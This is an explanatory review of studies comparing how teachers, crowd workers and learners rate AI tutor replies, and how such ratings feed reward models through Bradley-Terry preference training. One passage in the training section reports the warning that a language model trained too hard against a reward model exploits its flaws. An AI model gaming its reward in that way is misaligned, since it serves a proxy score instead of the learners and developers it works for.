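# How educators, crowd workers and learners rate the same AI tutoring replies

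## What is being rated, by whom, and how do ratings reach a model?

An AI tutor is a chatbot, now usually a large language model, that helps a student with a problem in conversation. Developers ask people to rate its replies to find out how well it teaches. The ratings can also be used as training data, and the choice of raters may then affect how the tutor teaches.

Suppose a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 answers x = 25/3. The student probably added 5 to the right-hand side instead of subtracting it, got 3x = 25, and divided by 3. A solution-giving reply from the tutor states the answer or the full working, such as "Subtract 5 from both sides to get 3x = 15, then divide by 3 to get x = 5." A hint-based reply gives a question, cue or partial step, such as "What must you do to both sides to remove the +5?", and leaves the student to finish.

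A rater could reasonably choose either reply. The student can evidently divide by 3 and got one step wrong, so the hint addresses that step and leaves the practice to the student. Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) interviewed six teachers and academics for *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, the first technical report on Google's LearnLM tutoring models, and drew from the interviews the principle that a tutor should not give away solutions prematurely. Giving the solution may not be premature if the student has already had two hints and repeated the same answer, because a third hint may only frustrate them.

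Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, had four annotators compare replies to students' mistakes. The annotators agreed that asking questions or giving hints is normally better than giving the solution, but that giving the solution is better once the conversation shows that step-by-step help has failed. The rating form that Jurenka and colleagues used also has one item for not giving away answers too quickly and another for not withholding information unproductively.

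The better reply also depends on what the student wants. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test in which 20 AI assistants tutor simulated users, some learner profiles want a hint first and others want a demonstration first on the same maths tasks, so two conversations that reach the same correct answer can earn different credit. Because the learners are simulated, the test is weak evidence of how many real students want each. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) surveyed 330 students. Only 3.0% wanted the tutor to provide the correct answer directly when they were stuck, and 54.9% of the open-ended responses said that an AI tutor should never do so. Students might rate a tutor differently when homework is due soon, but it would still be unsafe to assume that learners want answers while teachers want hints.

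### Who rates, and what they see

Educator raters are teachers, tutors or pedagogy experts recruited for their teaching experience. *LearnLM* (2024), a later report by Google's LearnLM Team, required these raters to have an advanced degree and at least two years of tutoring experience. *Sherpa* (2026), which presents a model trained to adapt its teaching, used 96 high school teachers from Prolific, an online platform for finding paid study participants.

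Generalist raters are paid annotators or crowd workers who need no teaching experience. Jurenka and colleagues also recruited through Prolific, and their basic requirements were fluent English, at least 20 earlier studies and a 99% approval rate. They asked generalists to flag gibberish or off-topic messages and to spot factual claims, but had only people with pedagogical expertise judge teaching quality.

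Learner raters judge a tutor after trying to learn from it. In the same report, learners spent 45 minutes with a tutor discussing an educational video of their choice, then answered seven questions about the session. They too were paid Prolific participants, so learner and generalist raters can be similar people who differ mainly in whether they took part in the lesson. Some studies instead use role-played learners, meaning participants, often educators, who act as a student in a scripted scenario and then rate the tutor.

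A study can ask raters to score each reply on its own or to choose the better of two replies shown side by side. Single-reply scores might run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" for each of several teaching qualities. Jurenka and colleagues describe these scores as faster and cheaper to collect but harder to calibrate, since one rater's "agree" may be another's "strongly agree". Side-by-side comparison reduces that problem but costs more, and the order of the replies can sway raters.

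The two methods can also disagree about the same pair. Petukhova and Kochmar first ranked replies by a provisional weighted sum of eight labelled qualities, with a maximum of 4.55 points. A reply that states the correct answer loses 0.125 points, while one that only partly locates the mistake loses 0.5. The hint about the +5 directs the student to the faulty step without naming the error, so on those two items it could well score lower than the full solution. Yet when their annotators compared replies directly, in one case they chose a reply that led the student step by step, although it had the lower weighted score.

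Ratings also depend on how much of the conversation the rater sees. A rater who sees the whole conversation can read the student's response to a hint instead of guessing whether the hint will work. Jurenka and colleagues note that single turns are easier to rate and suit less expert raters, but that some teaching qualities do not show in one turn. To partly make up for this, raters using their turn-level form judge whether the tutor should show each quality at that point and whether the tutor does show it.

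Someone then has to combine the raters' answers, and the method affects the result. The teachers in *Sherpa* compared 320 pairs of short replies, with three judgments per pair. Leaving out ties, they favoured the trained model over the base model in 79.6% of individual judgments (728 against 187). By majority vote, the trained model won 270 pairs and lost 34, which is 89% of the pairs with a winner. The second figure is higher because a majority vote drops the dissenting judgment from each two-to-one split. A dataset that stores only the winner of each pair loses those judgments too.

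### From choices to a training signal

Preference data record which of two replies a rater judged better. Developers usually train on these data through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preference data and use them to train a reward model, which scores replies. Finally, the language model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

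The reward model is commonly a language model with a small added layer that outputs a single number for a reply, given the conversation before it. The link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For the equation example it reads:

P(hint preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_hint - r_solution)))

P(hint preferred) is the probability that a rater picks the hint, r_hint and r_solution are the reward model's scores for the two replies, and exp is the exponential function. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 4 and 3 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 0. Equal scores give a probability of one half, which approaches 1 as r_hint rises above r_solution and 0 as it falls below.

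Training uses the formula to infer scores from the raters' recorded choices. For each choice, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reply the rater chose, and training adjusts the scores to make the average penalty small. If ten raters see the two replies and seven choose the hint, the best fit to this pair alone scores the hint higher by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If only three choose the hint, the best fit scores the solution higher by the same amount. The student and the replies are the same in both cases, and only the raters or what they were told differs. The formula has no term for who the rater is, so when a dataset pools several groups, each reply gets a single score for all of them.

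A real reward model learns from many rated pairs and then scores replies that no human has rated. This makes it useful, but it also spreads its errors to new conversations. If it has learned that replies ending in a question tend to win, it may score a question highly even when the student is clearly tired of being asked. Lambert describes the reward as at best a proxy for what developers want, and warns that a language model trained too hard against it will exploit its flaws. Developers therefore add terms that limit how far the model may drift. If raters prefer a hint by 7 to 3, the trained tutor need not hint seven times in ten, because training rewards the higher score and, without such limits, would push the tutor to hint every time.

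*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) states formally that pairwise choices identify only differences in reward, so a feature that never differs within a pair does not affect the fitted scores. If every pair in a preference dataset compares two full solutions, the choices of even the most experienced teachers cannot reveal their views on hints.

The meaning of a rating also depends on the question raters were asked. For the preference data in *LearnLM*, raters labelled replies by how closely they followed a system instruction, not by how well they taught in general. This instruction is text from a developer or teacher that opens each conversation and tells the model how to behave. A reward model trained on those labels learns to score how closely replies follow a teaching instruction. The team found training with this preference data significantly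 more effective than training on example conversations alone, but gives no figures for the comparison.

Ratings can also reach a model without a reward model. The tutor in Jurenka and colleagues learned only from example conversations, and the team used ratings to evaluate it. The ratings still had some influence, because developers read feedback and act on it. After hearing that earlier versions slowed and frustrated learners with unnecessary questions, the team steered the model to withhold answers less. This route is slower and harder to trace than RLHF.

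### Expertise, position and instructions

Studies that compare groups of raters often vary expertise, position and instructions together, so any of the three could explain why the groups disagree. Expertise is what the rater knows about teaching. Position is whether the rater takes part as a student or reads the exchange as a teacher would. Instructions are what the rater is told to look for, including the wording of the question and any pedagogical rubric (a written list of teaching qualities to score against). The designs described so far combine these factors in different ways.

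| Study and task | Teaching expertise | Position | What raters judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurenka and colleagues, learner questionnaire | No requirement | Took part, trying to learn | Their own session, in seven questions |
| Jurenka and colleagues, turn ratings | Pedagogy experts | Read transcripts | Whether each reply should show a given quality, and whether it does |
| *LearnLM*, role-play | Pedagogy experts | Acted as a scripted student | Which tutor they preferred |
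| *LearnLM*, transcript review | Pedagogy experts | Read transcripts | Which tutor demonstrated better tutoring |
| *Sherpa* | High school teachers | Read single replies in context | Which reply did the better teaching |
| Petukhova and Kochmar | Degree in computer science or language processing | Read single replies in context | Which reply was better |

The two tasks in Jurenka and colleagues differ in the raters' expertise, their position (taking part in the conversation or reading the transcript) and the wording of the questions, so any of these could explain a gap between learners and educators. The two LearnLM tasks come closer to isolating position because both pools of raters met the same recruitment standard, although the wording of the questions still differs. A side study on medical education in the same report isolates position less well, because medical students played the learners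 and physicians who teach read the transcripts, so the two groups differ in both expertise and position.

Petukhova and Kochmar recruited annotators for their degrees in computer science or natural language processing, not for a background in teaching. The annotators still ranked hints ahead of solutions in most situations, so a preference for hints does not require a teaching background. They settled the ranking through group discussion, and it is hard to tell how much the discussion shaped this preference because no second group worked without one.

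Instructions can in principle override the other two. If a system instruction forbids revealing answers and the study asks which reply obeys it, a teacher and a crowd worker should both pick the question about the +5, whatever they privately think. If the instruction calls for a worked solution after every error, both should pick the full working. It is less certain that raters behave this way, and Lambert lists among the field's open questions whether professional crowd workers follow the preferences they are told to apply or their own values. A clean test for tutoring would show teachers and crowd workers the same pairs of replies with the same question, then change the question and keep the same raters.

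### Measuring agreement

Raters within one group also differ, and the percentage of matching answers measures this poorly because some answers match by chance. If two raters each say "yes" to 90% of replies at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that. Fleiss' kappa, another common statistic, makes a similar correction.

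Jurenka and colleagues report an alpha of 0.36 across all the qualities in their turn-level ratings for conversations with their own tutor, and 0.33 for the comparison model. They cite similar values from other work on rating chatbot replies. Petukhova and Kochmar report a kappa of 0.72 for their four annotators, and 0.62 on pairs of replies with close provisional scores. The first study's raters judged nine qualities separately, while the second's made an overall choice between two replies, so the difference in agreement doesn't show that computer scientists judge teaching more reliably than teachers do.

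Raters may often disagree because they are careless or the question is vague, but also because both replies are sound, as with the equation. When they mostly agree, it may be only because they all followed the same instruction.

Disagreement among raters also limits a reward model's measured accuracy. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of reply pairs in which the model's choice of the better reply matches the human label; guessing gives 0.5. If raters split 7 to 3 on every pair, even a model that always picks the majority's favourite will match only 70% of individual choices. The same measure applies to LLM judges, which are language models used in place of human raters. Petukhova and Kochmar tested three commercial models as judges on 337 pairs and found accuracies from 0.58 to 0.66, which they considered too low for large-scale labelling.

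## Have teachers and crowd workers rated the same tutoring replies, and did they differ?

We found no study in which educators and crowd workers answered the same question about the same tutoring replies. Such data may exist, since the closest study put most of its crowd results in an appendix and other teams may have left theirs out of their papers. The evidence so far is indirect. One study compares two groups of teachers, and some datasets of general chatbot replies have labels from both subject experts and crowd workers.

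Most evaluations of AI tutors recruit only one kind of rater. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) had 31 educators with degrees in education score an AI tutor's teaching plans. *EducationQ* (2025) had seven educators and one of the study's authors compare 50 pairs of teaching dialogues. *LearnLM* used 228 pedagogy experts and no generalists to review transcripts. *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus* (2025) recruited two graduate students in education on the assumption that accurate ratings require pedagogical knowledge. Studies that hire only educators can't test this reasonable assumption.

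*Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?* (2024) instead hired three freelancers from Upwork to rank explanations given in conversation. The three often disagreed (their joint agreement score was 0.167), but in many of their written reasons they praised replies that asked a question. One liked a reply that "asks a thought provoking question prompting deeper conversation." This shows that some crowd workers reward questions, but no teachers ranked the same explanations, so we can't tell whether teachers would have rewarded them more.

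Crowd platforms can also supply teachers. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) recruited its raters through Prolific and asked for some teaching experience, and the teachers in *Sherpa* also came from Prolific. Readers therefore can't reliably tell from the word "crowd" whether a paper's raters have taught, which matters for the study that comes closest to a direct comparison.

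### Two groups of teachers in PATS

*PATS* (Rooein, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) tested a tutor that adapts its teaching to the student's personality. The tutor picks one of the student's traits, chooses a matching strategy from a list (such as role-play for an extroverted student), plans how to use it and replies. The team compared it with a tutor given only a simple prompt, and with one also given a description of the student's personality but no list of strategies. A language model played the students, third-graders describing a cartoon or discussing a story.

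The team first hired 120 raters through Prolific. The paper calls them both educators and crowd workers, but the recruitment filter admitted only teachers who were fluent in English and had a higher-education degree. They therefore count as educators in this report, and the study has no group of generalist crowd workers.

Each Prolific rater compared ten pairs of conversations, and at least three raters saw each pair. They preferred the PATS tutor to the simple one 54.7% of the time and to the personality-informed one 54.3% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Both preferences were small but statistically significant (p = 0.012 and p = 0.019). Agreement between raters was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.14 for one comparison and 0.16 for the other.

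Each rater also saw an eleventh pair with a hidden instruction to pick a particular option. Only 42% of the raters passed this check. Rooein and colleagues say this rate is worse than random and casts doubt on the results. They left the failed cases out of the percentages above, but many of the raters who passed may also have missed the instruction, since someone choosing at random would pass half the time.

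The team then hired four teachers by email, who answered five questions about each pair, covering motivation, fit to the student's personality, proactivity, engagement and empathy. The main text reports 40 pairs per baseline, but the method section reports 40 in total, or 20 per baseline. The total of 40 fits the workload, because four teachers rating 30 pairs each would give three ratings per pair.

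These teachers favoured the PATS tutor over both baselines on all five questions. Most of the percentages in the text are ranges that combine the teachers with three LLM judges. Against the simple tutor, for example, PATS won 85–90% of pairs on motivation and 60–75% on engagement. The text gives a separate figure for the teachers only on proactivity, where they preferred PATS in 75% of pairs, compared with 45–65% for the LLM judges. The teachers' figure represents 15 of 20 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%.

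| | Teachers recruited on Prolific | Teachers hired by email |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 120 | 4 |
| Pay | £9 an hour | $80 an hour |
| Material | 200 dialogues | 40 pairs of dialogues |
| Question | One overall choice | Five separate choices |
| Preference for PATS over the simple tutor | 54.7%, ties counting half | 75% on proactivity, by majority of three |
| Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.14 and 0.16 | Not reported |

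Both groups picked the same winner, and the teachers hired by email did so by a wider margin. The groups answered different questions, and the majority vote probably widened the teachers' margin, as it did in *Sherpa*, so the gap between 54.7% and 75% doesn't show that the teachers were better raters. The paper gives no agreement figure for the four teachers, although low agreement was one reason for distrusting the Prolific group.

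It is unclear which question the Prolific raters were answering, because their instructions asked which teacher adapted better to the student's personality, while the comparison screen asked which dialogue gave the better learning experience overall. The instructions also gave a friendly tone and playful role-play as examples of good adaptation for extroverted students. Raters then favoured dialogues that used those strategies, clearly against the simple tutor (p = 0.002) and less clearly against the other tutor (p = 0.060). They may have liked the strategies or recognised them from the instructions.

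The study also can't show how teachers choose between a hint and a solution. The prompts told all three tutors to nudge the student and avoid doing the describing themselves, so the raters had no solution-giving tutor to choose.

### Google's division of labour

Google's first LearnLM report used both generalists and educators but gave them different jobs. Jurenka and colleagues checked the tutor's facts in three steps, each with a separate pool of Prolific participants. One group of generalists flagged bad messages. A second marked factual claims in the remaining messages and judged whether a web search could in principle verify them. Subject specialists then looked up each claim and gave the URLs of the pages they used. The accuracy evaluation collected 39,128 ratings from 194 people. Raters with pedagogical expertise, also recruited through Prolific, judged the teaching.

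The report matches raters to tasks for practical reasons. It says educators are harder to recruit than learners but give the most valid judgments of teaching, while learners cannot always judge teaching or accuracy. The team also thinks rating whole conversations requires experts in teaching. The three-step fact check appears to follow the same reasoning, since most people can spot a factual claim in a chemistry lesson but fewer can tell whether it is right.

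The team did not test this reasoning by giving generalists the pedagogy form. It also did not systematically study how each design choice affects the validity of the ratings, leaving that to future work. Its list of possible perspectives includes only learners and educators, and omits people who neither teach nor are trying to learn from the tutor. That omission matters for training because the people who label preference data for chatbots are often in that position. The report raises but does not answer the questions of whether reward models should learn from learners' preferences, educators' preferences or both, and how to combine the two.

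Earlier evaluations also had difficulty finding experts. For *The AI Teacher Test* (2022), Tack and Piech had chatbots reply to students in real dialogues in parallel with the human teacher. Raters judged which reply sounded more like a teacher, showed a better understanding of the student and helped the student more. The BEA 2023 shared task, a competition to generate teacher replies, used the same three criteria to judge its top entries. Jurenka and colleagues count both among evaluations that used fewer than ten experts, and attribute such small numbers to the difficulty of reaching people with pedagogical expertise. Their description is second-hand and does not establish who the raters were or whether they had taught. If their numbers are right, each group was too small to show how teachers in general differ from crowd workers.

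The wording of those three points matters as much as the number of raters, because later studies copied it. Jurenka and colleagues call this framework the most commonly used for human evaluation of AI tutors and adapted it for their side-by-side comparisons. None of the points mentions hints or solutions, so raters may honestly interpret "helped the student more" in different ways. When comparing replies to 3x + 5 = 20, a teacher may think of the next equation the student will face, while a crowd worker may think of the one on the page.

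### Experts and crowd workers on general chatbot replies

Outside tutoring, some datasets have labels from both crowd workers and experts on the same pairs of replies. The largest described here is MultiPref, in which two crowd workers and two experts labelled each of 10,461 pairs of chatbot replies to general requests. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the dataset to train reward models, describes these experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject.

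Agreement among MultiPref's annotators is low. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that they diverged on about 39% of pairs, with a weighted kappa of 0.268 across all annotators. Weighted kappa measures agreement, penalising large differences more than small ones. These figures do not separate experts from crowd workers.

Jha (2026) made that separation in *Whose Gold?*. The two experts on a pair gave different labels 50.1% of the time, so half the dataset has no expert majority without a rule for breaking ties. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers did too. On those pairs, experts and crowd workers gave different labels 23.6% of the time, often because one group called a tie. They picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Across all pairs, the rate of opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the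 rule for ties.

Chance could produce a rate of about 9.2% even if experts and crowd workers did not differ. Suppose every rater, expert or not, picks the generally preferred reply 80% of the time. Two raters will then agree with each other 68% of the time, and when two pairs are each unanimous, they will name opposite winners in about 11% of cases. Shuffling the four raters on each item into mixed pairs and checking whether the rate falls would show how much of the 9.2% comes from expertise, but Jha does not report this baseline.

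A second dataset in the same paper adds to this doubt. For MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, Jha compared the benchmark's own authors with recruited experts. Neither group was made up of crowd workers, yet they chose opposite winners on 8.5% of the 246 items where each group was unanimous. The two datasets differ in their tasks and models, so this isn't a clean control. Still, the gap between the two figures would probably be larger if expertise were the main cause of reversals.

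There is better evidence that LLM judges agree with the two groups at different rates. Jha had three open-weight models label a sample of MultiPref, and each agreed more often with the crowd majority than with the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. These figures cover only items where the judge gave the same answer when the order of the replies was reversed. Across all items, the gaps are only 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two of the judges the confidence interval reaches zero. If experts and crowd workers were interchangeable, the judges should have agreed with both about equally. Jha suggests that open-weight models may have learned crowd preferences from their training data, but could not test this. For tutoring, the result is a reason not to use an LLM judge in place of teachers merely because it agrees with crowd workers.

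Expert labels and crowd labels ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order. Changing the group moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, and most of the models were further apart than that. A study that compares two very different tutors may therefore find the same winner with either group of raters. With ten models, however, Jha estimates a 0.86 probability that the same shift would change the order somewhere in the ranking. Agreement on the overall winner is also weaker evidence of what a reward model will learn, because a reward model learns from the individual pairs. Jha expects reward models to pick up the differences between groups but did not train any.

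These results apply only partly to tutoring. A physicist who has never taught counts as an expert in MultiPref when the request is about physics. That physicist is well placed to notice a false statement, but the hint and the worked solution to 3x + 5 = 20 are both correct, and choosing between them requires a view about learning. The MultiPref annotators also judged which reply was more helpful, truthful and harmless, but were not asked whether anyone would learn from it. Most people who send a chatbot a general request want the answer, so experts and crowd workers both have reason to prefer the reply that gives it. Teachers and crowd workers rating replies to a student could differ more than these two groups do.

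Teachers and crowd workers could also differ less, because a crowd worker who knows the replies are for a student, and remembers being one, might well rank hints above solutions, as Petukhova and Kochmar's computer scientists usually did.

### Careless raters and raters with a different standard

If teachers and crowd workers disagree about the same tutoring replies, the crowd workers may have rated carelessly or wanted something different from a tutor. These explanations have different consequences for training.

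Take the simplest kind of carelessness, choosing at random. If a is the share of judgments that raters make with attention, and p is the share of those attentive judgments that favour the hint, then

observed preference for the hint = a × p + (1 − a) × 0.5

Suppose teachers favour the hint 80% of the time. A crowd that shares their standard but pays attention only half the time, and otherwise chooses at random, will favour it 65% of the time. An attentive crowd with a different standard might favour it 30% of the time. Random choices can move the share towards 50% but not past it.

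In the Bradley-Terry model, the teachers' 80% preference for the hint means it scores 1.39 higher than the solution. The careless crowd's 65% reduces that gap to 0.62, and the attentive crowd's 30% puts the solution 0.85 ahead. A reward model trained on the careless crowd's choices would still score the hint higher, and developers could offset the noise by collecting more ratings. More ratings from the attentive crowd would only make the model favor the solution more reliably.

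Careless raters rarely choose at random. A hurried rater may habitually pick the longer reply, which in tutoring will often be the full worked solution. This habit produces a steady preference for solutions that doesn't reflect any view about teaching, but from the totals alone it looks the same as a different standard.

Agreement within the group helps show whether its raters share an unusual standard or choose at random. Those who share a standard agree more often, but careful raters may also disagree when both replies are sound. Pairs in which one reply is plainly bad are more useful. If a tutor tells the student that 15 divided by 3 is 4, raters should reject that reply whether they prefer full solutions or hints, but a rater who isn't reading will often miss the error. Rooein and colleagues included a few control pairs of this kind.

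If the Prolific teachers really shared the 75% preference that the four teachers showed on proactivity, and random choices lowered it to 54.7%, about four in five of their choices would have to be random. With that much noise, kappa, which measures agreement between raters, would be about 0.03 at most, but the actual figures were 0.14 and 0.16. Random choosing therefore probably does not account for the whole gap. Differences between the questions and in how the team combined the votes may explain some of the rest. The calculation is rough because it compares an overall judgment with a judgment of one quality.

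The code that Tack and Piech released with their test can re-estimate the tutors' teaching ability after removing outlier raters. This is a sensible precaution against people who click at random, but it can also remove raters who consistently apply a standard that most of the group does not share. If three raters in ten always prefer worked solutions, dropping them will raise the agreement figure but also remove the difference that a comparison of teachers and crowd workers is meant to find.

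## Does judging as a student rather than as a teacher change which tutor wins?

Two Google evaluations come close to answering this question. In each, one group of educators played students, talked to two AI tutors and rated them. A separately recruited group of educators then rated the tutors by reading the same pairs of conversations. In the reported results, the two groups never picked opposite winners. However, the educators who played students had weaker preferences, and in three comparisons they had no clear favourite while those who read the conversations did. Developers have since replaced all the models, so the difference between the groups matters more here than which tutor won.

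### LearnLM and three rivals, December 2024

For *LearnLM*, Google's team wrote 49 scenarios. Each gives the role-player a learning goal, a student persona, an opening message and a plan for the conversation, and gives the tutor a system instruction. In one scenario, a student's Python program miscounts the vowels and consonants in a sentence. The student wants a quick fix, gives minimal answers and shows no work. The system instruction is to guide the student without giving away the answer or the code, with a warning that the tutor will be fired if it helps the student cheat.

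Each role-player acted out a scenario with LearnLM and with another model, in random order and without knowing which was which. The other model was GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained further to make LearnLM. Conversations had to last at least ten turns and usually lasted about twenty. The role-player then answered four comparison questions: which tutor they preferred, which tutor adapted better to their needs, which conversation better helped them achieve their learning goal, and which conversation was the better experience.

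The transcript judges had a longer task. They read the scenario and then the two transcripts, one at a time. After each transcript, they scored the tutor's teaching on 29 statements, such as whether it asked questions that made the student think. After scoring both, they judged which tutor tutored better, was more like a very good human tutor, followed the system instruction better, adapted better to the student, and better helped the student achieve the learning goal.

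The team collected 2,360 conversations, in 1,180 pairs, and 10,192 assessments. About three judges reviewed each pair, which would give some 3,500 side-by-side verdicts, so the 10,192 presumably also includes ratings of single transcripts. The paper's participant counts are inconsistent, with 186 role-players and 248 judges in the overview but 168 and 228 in the descriptions of each stage.

Transcript judges preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by 31%, to Gemini 1.5 Pro by 13% and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11%. These figures are not win rates. They come from the estimated average of judges' answers on a seven-point scale from -3 (the rival was much better) to +3 (LearnLM was much better). If 100% stands for a unanimous +3, as it appears to, 31% is an average of 0.93 points, just short of "slightly better", and 11% is a third of a point.

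Very different sets of answers can produce +11%, which is an average of a third of a point. Judges might call LearnLM slightly better two-thirds of the time and slightly worse the rest, a win rate of 67%. Or one judge in nine might call LearnLM much better while the other eight see no difference.

The role-players also preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o, but they had no substantial preference between LearnLM and either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the appendix that reports these results, the team writes that the role-players preferred LearnLM over GPT-4o most strongly on "better tutoring" and likeness to a very good human tutor, but neither question is in the role-players' published questionnaire. Either the questionnaire is incomplete or the team described the judges' questions by mistake, so it is unclear exactly which questions the role-players answered.

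It is also uncertain how much the two pools really differed. Each pair of conversations had one role-player but about three judges, so the role-players' averages are less precise. If the three rivals shared the pairs equally, each role-player average rests on about 390 ratings. Assuming that ratings typically vary by about two points, the 95% margin of error would be roughly 7 percentage points, and wider after accounting for repeated ratings by the same people. A true preference of +5%, which is not far from the judges' +11%, could therefore look like no preference. The team does not report a test of the difference between the pools.

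### What the role-players wrote about answers

The role-players' written explanations show more directly what they thought of hints. The team sampled 203 of 1,024 explanations and coded them by theme. Whether the tutor gave away answers came up in 32 of the 94 explanations that favoured LearnLM (34%) and in 15 of the 80 that favoured another model (19%).

These counts don't show how many role-players wanted hints, because the coders marked the theme whether a comment favored hints or direct answers. One role-player praised LearnLM for going through the steps where the other tutor "just gave me the answer". Another complained that LearnLM was "too reticent to help by giving answers" when the student needed one. Still, role-players who preferred LearnLM raised the subject nearly twice as often, which suggests that some educators rewarded a tutor for holding back answers even when they were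 playing students.

The 32 sampled comments are pooled across all three rivals, and many could come from comparisons with GPT-4o, where the role-players had a clear preference. The comments therefore can't show whether answers mattered in the two comparisons without a clear favourite.

Role-players who preferred another model were more likely to mention clarity, the amount of information or the style of conversation, and one found LearnLM "a bit patronizing". These differences are only four or five percentage points, which chance could easily produce in samples of this size. Ratings of the experience fit the overall preferences better. The role-players gave LearnLM, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet similar ratings, and rated GPT-4o lower for warmth, usefulness and how much it raised their interest in the topic. They may have judged the tutors largely by how pleasant and useful they were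 to talk to.

### The arena, May 2025

*Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025) used the same two-stage design. Google had by then built LearnLM's teaching capabilities into Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it tested against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3, GPT-4o and ChatGPT-4o (the version of GPT-4o then running in the ChatGPT app). In the first stage, 189 educators played students in 1,333 match-ups of two conversations each. Another 206 educators and pedagogy experts then reviewed the transcripts and gave 4,306 assessments, about 3.2 per match-up.

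Gemini seems to have taken part in every match-up. The paper reports 49 scenarios and an average of 6.8 role-players per scenario for each pairing of models, or about 333 match-ups per pairing. The total of 1,333 match-ups is therefore about four pairings' worth, which fits Gemini facing each of its four rivals. Comparing every model with every other would have taken ten pairings.

The team used the Bradley-Terry model to turn choices between tutors into Elo ratings, the scale chess federations use to rank players. If ChatGPT-4o was compared only with Gemini, equal ratings mean that role-players who tried both chose each about half the time.

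When the team asked role-players, "In which conversation were you better able to achieve your learning goal?", Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o tied for first. The transcript judges were asked, "Which tutor better helped the student achieve their learning goal?" and put Gemini first. The paper charts both rankings but gives no win rate between Gemini and ChatGPT-4o for either question.

The paper reports that Gemini beat ChatGPT-4o in 61.0% of comparisons, excluding ties, when judges were asked "Which tutor demonstrated better tutoring?" The role-players' result was a tie, but they answered a different question as well as judging from a different position, so comparing the two results wouldn't isolate the effect of position. The abstract's figure of 73.2% can't be used for this comparison either, because it pools Gemini's results against all four rivals.

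| Comparison | Educators playing students | Educators reading transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| LearnLM and GPT-4o | Preferred LearnLM | Preferred LearnLM by +31% |
| LearnLM and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No substantial preference | Preferred LearnLM by +11% |
| LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro | No substantial preference | Preferred LearnLM by +13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o, on learning goals | Tied for first | Ranked Gemini first |

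### Did role-players tie the tutors because they wanted answers?

The arena team attributes the gap to a tension between what students find immediately helpful and what is sound teaching. It quotes an educator who, after playing a student opposite ChatGPT-4o, wrote that a lazy student would "have loved it" but that as a tutor it was "not good at all". One person can therefore hold both opinions of the same conversation, and the recorded preference may depend on which one the rater is asked for. But this is a single comment that the team selected, and other evidence in the paper makes the explanation less certain.

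The role-players' ranking does not fit a strong preference for direct answers. ChatGPT-4o drew complaints for giving answers away, but so did Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-4o, which one comment called an "answer-bot". The role-players ranked those last three below Gemini.

A mild preference for being given answers could still explain the tie, since it might have erased Gemini's lead over its closest rival and only reduced its lead over the others. But anything else that made Gemini somewhat less appealing to role-players would have had the same effect, and the paper's appendix suggests slow replies as a possible cause.

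In the appendix, which summarises the educators' comments under masked model names, role-players often complained that Model C was slow. Model C is evidently Gemini, because a comment listed under Model C appears in the main text as a comment about Gemini. One role-player reported waiting ten minutes for a reply, and another preferred Model A, evidently ChatGPT-4o, because the other tutor lagged. The transcript judges read finished conversations, so they did not have to wait. The team says it saw no delays from the external companies' models, but that does not cover Gemini, which it ran on its own experimental servers.

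A rough calculation shows how slow replies could have produced the tie. The judges' win rates for Gemini on "better tutoring" were 61% against ChatGPT-4o, 71% against Claude, 74% against o3 and 82% against GPT-4o. If the delay lowered Gemini's Bradley-Terry score by the same amount against every rival, just enough to turn 61% into 50%, the other win rates would fall to about 61%, 65% and 74%. Gemini would then tie with ChatGPT-4o and still beat the other three, as it did in the role-players' ranking. These win rates come from a different question, so the calculation shows only that the explanation is possible.

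ChatGPT-4o's manner is another possible cause. Several role-players found it friendly, engaging and human, and some liked its emojis, though others found them distracting. A student who feels at ease may well report a more successful session without caring whether the tutor gave a hint or a solution. The appendix does not show how many role-players felt this way, because its summaries of the comments, which Gemini 2.5 Pro itself wrote, give examples without counts.

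### Differences in the judges' task

The transcript judges' task could also have widened the gap, because they filled in a 25-item pedagogical rubric before choosing a tutor. At least five of its items favour hints over solutions, such as whether the tutor asks questions and lets students discover their own mistakes, though one discourages withholding information. A judge who has just scored these qualities is likely to think of them when deciding which tutor "better helped" the student. In the LearnLM study, the role-players first rated qualities such as the tutor's warmth and competence, which may have drawn their attention to their experience of the tutoring.

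The system instructions may have mattered as much as the rubric. In the LearnLM study, judges compared how well the two tutors followed these instructions, while the role-players' published questions don't cover them. In the Python scenario, a tutor that writes the corrected code breaks the instructions, so a judge can mark it down even without an opinion on whether hints are better. Arena judges' comments show this kind of reasoning. One wrote that a tutor "did not follow developer's instructions and did the work for the student."

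Even the two questions about learning goals differ slightly. Role-players said which tutor they were better able to achieve the goal with, and judges said which tutor better helped the student achieve it. If the goal is help with homework, a role-player who leaves with a finished assignment can fairly say they achieved it. A judge could agree but still give the tutor little credit for helping the student learn.

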